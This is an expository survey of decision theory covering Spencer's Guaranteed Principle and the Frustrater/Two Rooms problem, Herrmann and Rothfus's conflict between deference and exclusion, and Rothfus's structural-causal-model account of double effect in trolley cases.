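Spencer's own argument against CDT concerns how an agent values a choice she has not yet reached. He says that a decision *guarantees* $n if the agent knows of some particular option in it that would yield $n, and *forces* $n if she knows that every option would. His Guaranteed Principle says that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces a smaller amount. The rationale is that extra options can't harm someone who will choose well among them. A person who expects to choose badly may reasonably want fewer options, so Spencer restricts the principle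 to perfectly rational agents.

He applies it to a game against a predictor called the Frustrater. An envelope holds $40, and boxes A and B hold $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. The Frustrater has tried to predict which, and has divided the $100 accordingly:

| What the agent takes | It expected A | It expected B | It expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
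| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In the sequential version, Two Rooms, the agent first chooses between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she plays this game. Room 2 guarantees $40, so by the Guaranteed Principle she should prefer it. But a causalist who knows that she will always follow CDT prefers Room 1.

Once inside Room 2, she would never take the envelope, because the causal values of the two boxes always add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more. Suppose she assigns probability 0.4 to box A holding the whole $100, 0.4 to box B holding it, and 0.2 to an even split. Then A is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 50 as a present option, and so is B.

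From outside the rooms, taking A is a future event, and she values it by what it would indicate. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains that CDT uses unconditional probabilities for an agent's current options and conditional ones for everything else, including her own later acts. Suppose she has only a 0.2 chance of picking the box with all the money if there is one, and is equally likely to pick either box if the money is evenly split. Given that she takes A, there is a 0.16 probability that A holds the $100 and a 0.2 probability that the money is evenly split. Taking A is therefore worth 0.16 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26, and so is taking B. Room 2 is then worth 26 to her, so she takes the $35.

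Rothfus (2022) defends CDT in *A plan-based causal decision theory*. He traces the violation to this discrepancy between present and future acts, and suggests a version of CDT that appraises both in the same way and so respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem. Spencer had considered a similar move, which is to treat whole sequences of acts as options and give each a causal value. Entering Room 2 and taking either box is then worth 50, entering it and taking the envelope is worth 40, and entering Room 1 is worth 35, so the agent enters Room 2. Spencer rejected the move because he thinks these sequences aren't options. In his view, a person outside the rooms can decide which one to enter but can't yet decide what to take.

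If Rothfus's rule works roughly this way, an agent who follows it satisfies the principle but leaves with less money on average than the causalist who accepted $35, because she enters Room 2 and takes a box that is probably empty. Spencer doesn't blame the standard causalist for avoiding Room 2, since someone who knows she will pick an empty box does well to stay away. He thinks the causalist's mistake is being disposed to refuse the envelope. Valuing sequences as wholes doesn't change that disposition.

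Rothfus also showed that his remedy, appraising present and future acts symmetrically, is not enough to make causalists satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in general. The asymmetry explains the violation in Two Rooms, but removing it leaves CDT in conflict with the principle in other cases.

Solomon proposes to deal with the envelope directly by making the causalist risk-averse. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, which starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse agent, r(p) might be p². If she gives a probability of 0.5 to an even split and 0.25 to each of the other arrangements, each box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25. The envelope is worth 40, so she would take it, and Room 2 is now better than Room 1.

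This works less well once the agent takes her own deliberation into account. If she were certain of taking the envelope, she would expect to find $50 in each box and would want a box instead. For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, Solomon calculates that she ends up about 85% confident of taking the envelope. That leaves her with about a 13% risk of getting an empty box. By the same risk-weighted formula, Room 2 is then worth only about 30 to her from outside, and she would choose Room 1 after all.

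The proposal would also be awkward for Rothfus, because the function p² produces Allais's pattern of preferences, the kind that Rothfus's dissertation criticised. Solomon allows that causalists who reject risk aversion may look to Rothfus's plan-based theory instead.

### A difficulty for more than two theories

Evidentialists can be dynamically inconsistent too, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In "Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice" (2024), Rothfus argues that under the epistemic assumptions that validate the charges against EDT and CDT, every decision theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent. He then surveys the lessons theorists of rational choice might draw.

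The only ways to escape a result of this form are to reject the assumptions about belief, give up a postulate or accept inconsistency. The insurance case shows the drawback of each. The problematic assumption there is that a rational agent may treat her own act as evidence about an earlier prediction. Autonomy rules this out, but the agent then has to disregard the predictor's success when she thinks about herself. She could instead keep her beliefs and stick to her original plan because she adopted it. After taking both boxes, she would then bet against a predictor that she is 90% sure was right, and by her own estimate that bet is worth 30 less than the other. Or she could follow CDT at each step, as Spencer thinks she may, and accept a sure loss of $15.

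Rothfus's result weakens Ahmed's argument that EDT is better than CDT because CDT is inconsistent. If every theory that meets the two postulates is inconsistent under the same assumptions, inconsistency is no reason to prefer one such theory to another. An evidentialist could still argue that EDT fails less often or less badly, or that its failures are easier to excuse. Gallow's case gives her some support, because in it the causalist pays $60 for nothing and the evidentialist does not.

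But Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against relying on such comparisons. He argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and he describes a dynamic choice problem where evidentialists predictably end up with less than causalists.

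## Deference to better information, and double effect

Rothfus's 2024 result on sequential choice applies to many decision theories besides EDT and CDT. "Deference and Decision", which he wrote with Daniel Herrmann, is similarly general, but the problem it identifies can arise in a single choice. The paper has appeared in *Theory and Decision*. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it in the October 2026 special issue on dynamic decision theory, which Spohn, Rothfus and Mantas Radzvilas introduced.

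Herrmann and Rothfus consider two principles. The first, *exclusion* for short, is that an agent should never use the value of events inconsistent with her evidence to assess what to do. The second, *deference*, is that an agent who knows what a more informed version of herself would do should do the same with her current information. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they prove that no decision theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree can satisfy both principles.

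Each principle is plausible by itself. Someone who knows that a shop is shut has no reason to consider what she could have bought there. Deference resembles a principle that Savage illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy it without waiting for the result. The agreement condition is mild, since it allows a theory to recommend any option in Newcomb's problem, where EDT and CDT disagree.

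### How the principles collide

The student deciding whether to study for an exam can illustrate the conflict. Passing is worth 100 to her and failing 0. Studying lowers her utility by 10 but raises her chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. We can then add an oracle that could tell her the result in advance.

1. If she learned that she would pass, her evidence would rule out failing. By exclusion, her choice should then not depend on how bad failing is, so she should choose as she would if failing were as good as passing. EDT and CDT agree that in that case studying would be wasted effort. She should not study.
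2. If she learned that she would fail, her choice should not depend on how good passing is. She should choose as she would if passing were no better than failing, and again both theories recommend not studying.
3. So she knows, before the oracle speaks, that a better-informed version of herself would not study. By deference, she should not study now.
4. But EDT and CDT agree that she should study now.

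A theory that follows them on the last point has to violate one of the principles, and EDT violates deference. If an evidentialist learned that she would pass, she would compare 90 for studying with 100 for not studying. If she learned that she would fail, she would compare −10 with 0. She wouldn't study in either case, but she does study if she learns neither.

CDT breaks exclusion instead. If studying never does harm, the causalist has three hypotheses: she passes either way (probability 0.4), she passes only if she studies (0.5), or she fails either way (0.1). Suppose she thinks herself as likely to study as not, and the oracle tells her that she will pass. Her probability for the first hypothesis rises to about 0.62, and her probability for the second falls to about 0.38. Studying is worth 90, and not studying is worth 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 0 = 62, so she studies. But this calculation includes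 the value of failing, 0, even though she knows she will not fail. If the oracle tells her that she will fail, studying is worth about 61 and not studying is worth 0. She therefore studies whatever she hears, which fits with deference.

The causalist has a good reply. A driver approaching a red light may be sure she won't crash, because she is sure she will brake. She still brakes because of what would happen if she didn't. Exclusion is less convincing when the agent's own act prevents the excluded event.

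An evidentialist can object to deference on similar grounds. The oracle's news is about something that studying influences, so letting it count against studying repeats the student's original mistake. The evidentialist could agree to defer only to information about things her act can't affect. This restriction removes EDT's difficulty in the exam case but not in Newcomb's problem. There her act can't affect what is in the opaque box, yet she takes one box while knowing she would take both if she saw inside. *Deference done better* (2021), a paper about deferring to experts, proposes that deferring to someone involves preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. By that standard, the evidentialist does not defer to a version of herself who has seen inside the box.

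Restricting deference in this way doesn't make it compatible with exclusion either. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, a sealed envelope contains a second forecast of the agent's choice, which she knows to be infallible, and she is fined $10,000 if she takes both boxes when the envelope forecasts one. The fine doesn't affect EDT's recommendation to take one box, since she is certain she will never pay it. If she thinks the envelope is equally likely to forecast one box or two, CDT assigns taking both boxes an expected fine of $5,000. This outweighs the extra $1,000 she would get, so CDT also recommends one box.

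Exclusion implies that removing a fine she is certain not to pay should change nothing, so she should still take one box when there is no fine. But without the fine, under both EDT and CDT, she should take both boxes once she has seen what the opaque box contains. Deference then implies that she should take both now.

In both cases, as in Ahmed's objections to CDT, the act is evidence about something it does not cause. Once the student knows that she will pass, not studying would be a sign that she would have passed anyway.

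### Double effect in a causal model

Many people's moral judgments also depend on causal structure, not only on how many people survive. In "A Causal Modeler's Guide to Double Effect Reasoning", Rothfus develops a formal framework for stating such views and comparing them with consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences matter morally.

The doctrine of double effect is one such view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that result would not be. Philosophers trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

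- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, qualifies the classic doctrine of double effect by adding that an act that meets its conditions may still be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise.

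The standard illustrations are two trolley problems, which Judith Jarvis Thomson based on examples by Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't escape. In one version, a passer-by can throw a switch and divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the passer-by can stop the trolley only by pushing a bystander in front of it. Many people think throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the bystander is not, although each act kills one person and saves five.

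Rothfus represents such problems with structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations, where each equation shows how one variable depends on others. To find what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. A simple pair of models can show the difference between the two trolley cases. Let A be 1 if the passer-by acts, O be 1 if the one person dies, and F be 1 if the five die, where each is 0 otherwise.

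| | Throwing the switch | Pushing the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the one | O = A | O = A |
| Deaths of the five | F = 1 − A | F = 1 − O |
| Result of acting, if the one were somehow spared (O set to 0) | The five live | The five die |

Throwing the switch would still save the five if the person on the side track jumped clear, so that person's death is a side effect. In the pushing model, the act can save the five only through O, so the death is a means.

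These equations don't yet represent the agent's goal. Someone who throws the switch because he wants the person on the side track dead fits the same model as someone who throws it to save the five. Rothfus calls his models "suitably supplemented" structural causal models, and any model of double effect must somehow include the agent's goal. Once the goal is given, the means are the events on the causal path from the act to that goal.

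In Rothfus's framework, consequentialist and double-effect theories can be seen as applying the same decision rule to different inputs. For example, if the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, a consequentialist might count every death as −1, while a double-effect theorist might count a death as −1 when it is a side effect and −10 when it serves as a means.

| Option | Consequentialist value | Double-effect value |
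|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Throw the switch | −1 | −1 |
| Push the bystander | −1 | −10 |

Both theorists throw the switch, but only the consequentialist pushes the bystander. The double-effect theorist's numbers depend on how a death comes about as well as on whether it occurs, so sharing a rule with consequentialism doesn't make double effect a form of it.

The weight of ten is arbitrary, and it makes pushing permissible if doing so saves more than ten people. A finite weight suits non-absolute versions of the doctrine, such as Warren Quinn's, which require a larger benefit to justify the more objectionable way of causing harm. It cannot represent traditional Catholic applications, in which the prohibition on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute.

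The verdicts are open to dispute. Thomson argued in 2008, against her earlier view, that a bystander should not throw the switch, and some absolutists deny that the doctrine permits it. If they are right, the inputs in the table are wrong even for the switch case, and fitting a model to common intuitions would reproduce the error.

Writing down the causal structure first does help keep moral disapproval from affecting which harms a modeller classifies as intended. Joshua Knobe's experiments have shown that people are more likely to call a harm intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many would say that this person intended the workman's death, but would not say so if the diversion had saved five people. The two cases have the same causal structure, so a modeller who uses the test above has to classify the death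 as a side effect in both. The act is still wrong in the wildflower case because saving a flower is not a proportionate reason for killing someone.

### How close must a harm be to the means?

Critics of double effect have long objected that some harms are so closely bound up with an agent's means that it is hard to say whether she intends them. They call this the problem of closeness. The pushing model hides the problem by using a single variable for the trolley hitting the bystander and for the bystander's death. The bystander's body stops the trolley, so the five would still be saved if the bystander miraculously survived the collision.

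A more detailed model gives the collision its own variable, B:

B = A, O = B, F = 1 − B.

Setting O to 0 now leaves the five alive, so the death counts as a side effect. Its value changes from −10 to −1, and the double-effect theorist ought to push the bystander. The two models agree about what happens if the bystander is pushed and what happens if not, so the verdict depends on how finely the modeller divides up the events. A structural causal model therefore doesn't solve the problem of closeness by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution of the problem has emerged.

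Quinn's version of the doctrine suggests one way to supplement the model. He distinguishes harming people by deliberately involving them in something that serves one's purpose from harming them without using them this way. The harm itself need not be useful. In the more detailed model, the collision involves the bystander, saves the five and causes the death, so pushing is again the more objectionable kind of harm. Throwing the switch is not, because the person on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue.

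This solution makes it harder for the doctrine to explain other cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his body to shield his comrades, and that use harms him. Defenders of double effect have traditionally said that he merely foresees his death, which distinguishes his act from suicide. Shelly Kagan objects that if someone else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm, even if the aim was to save the others. If the soldier's own act is in the same category, something other than double effect must explain why it is permissible.
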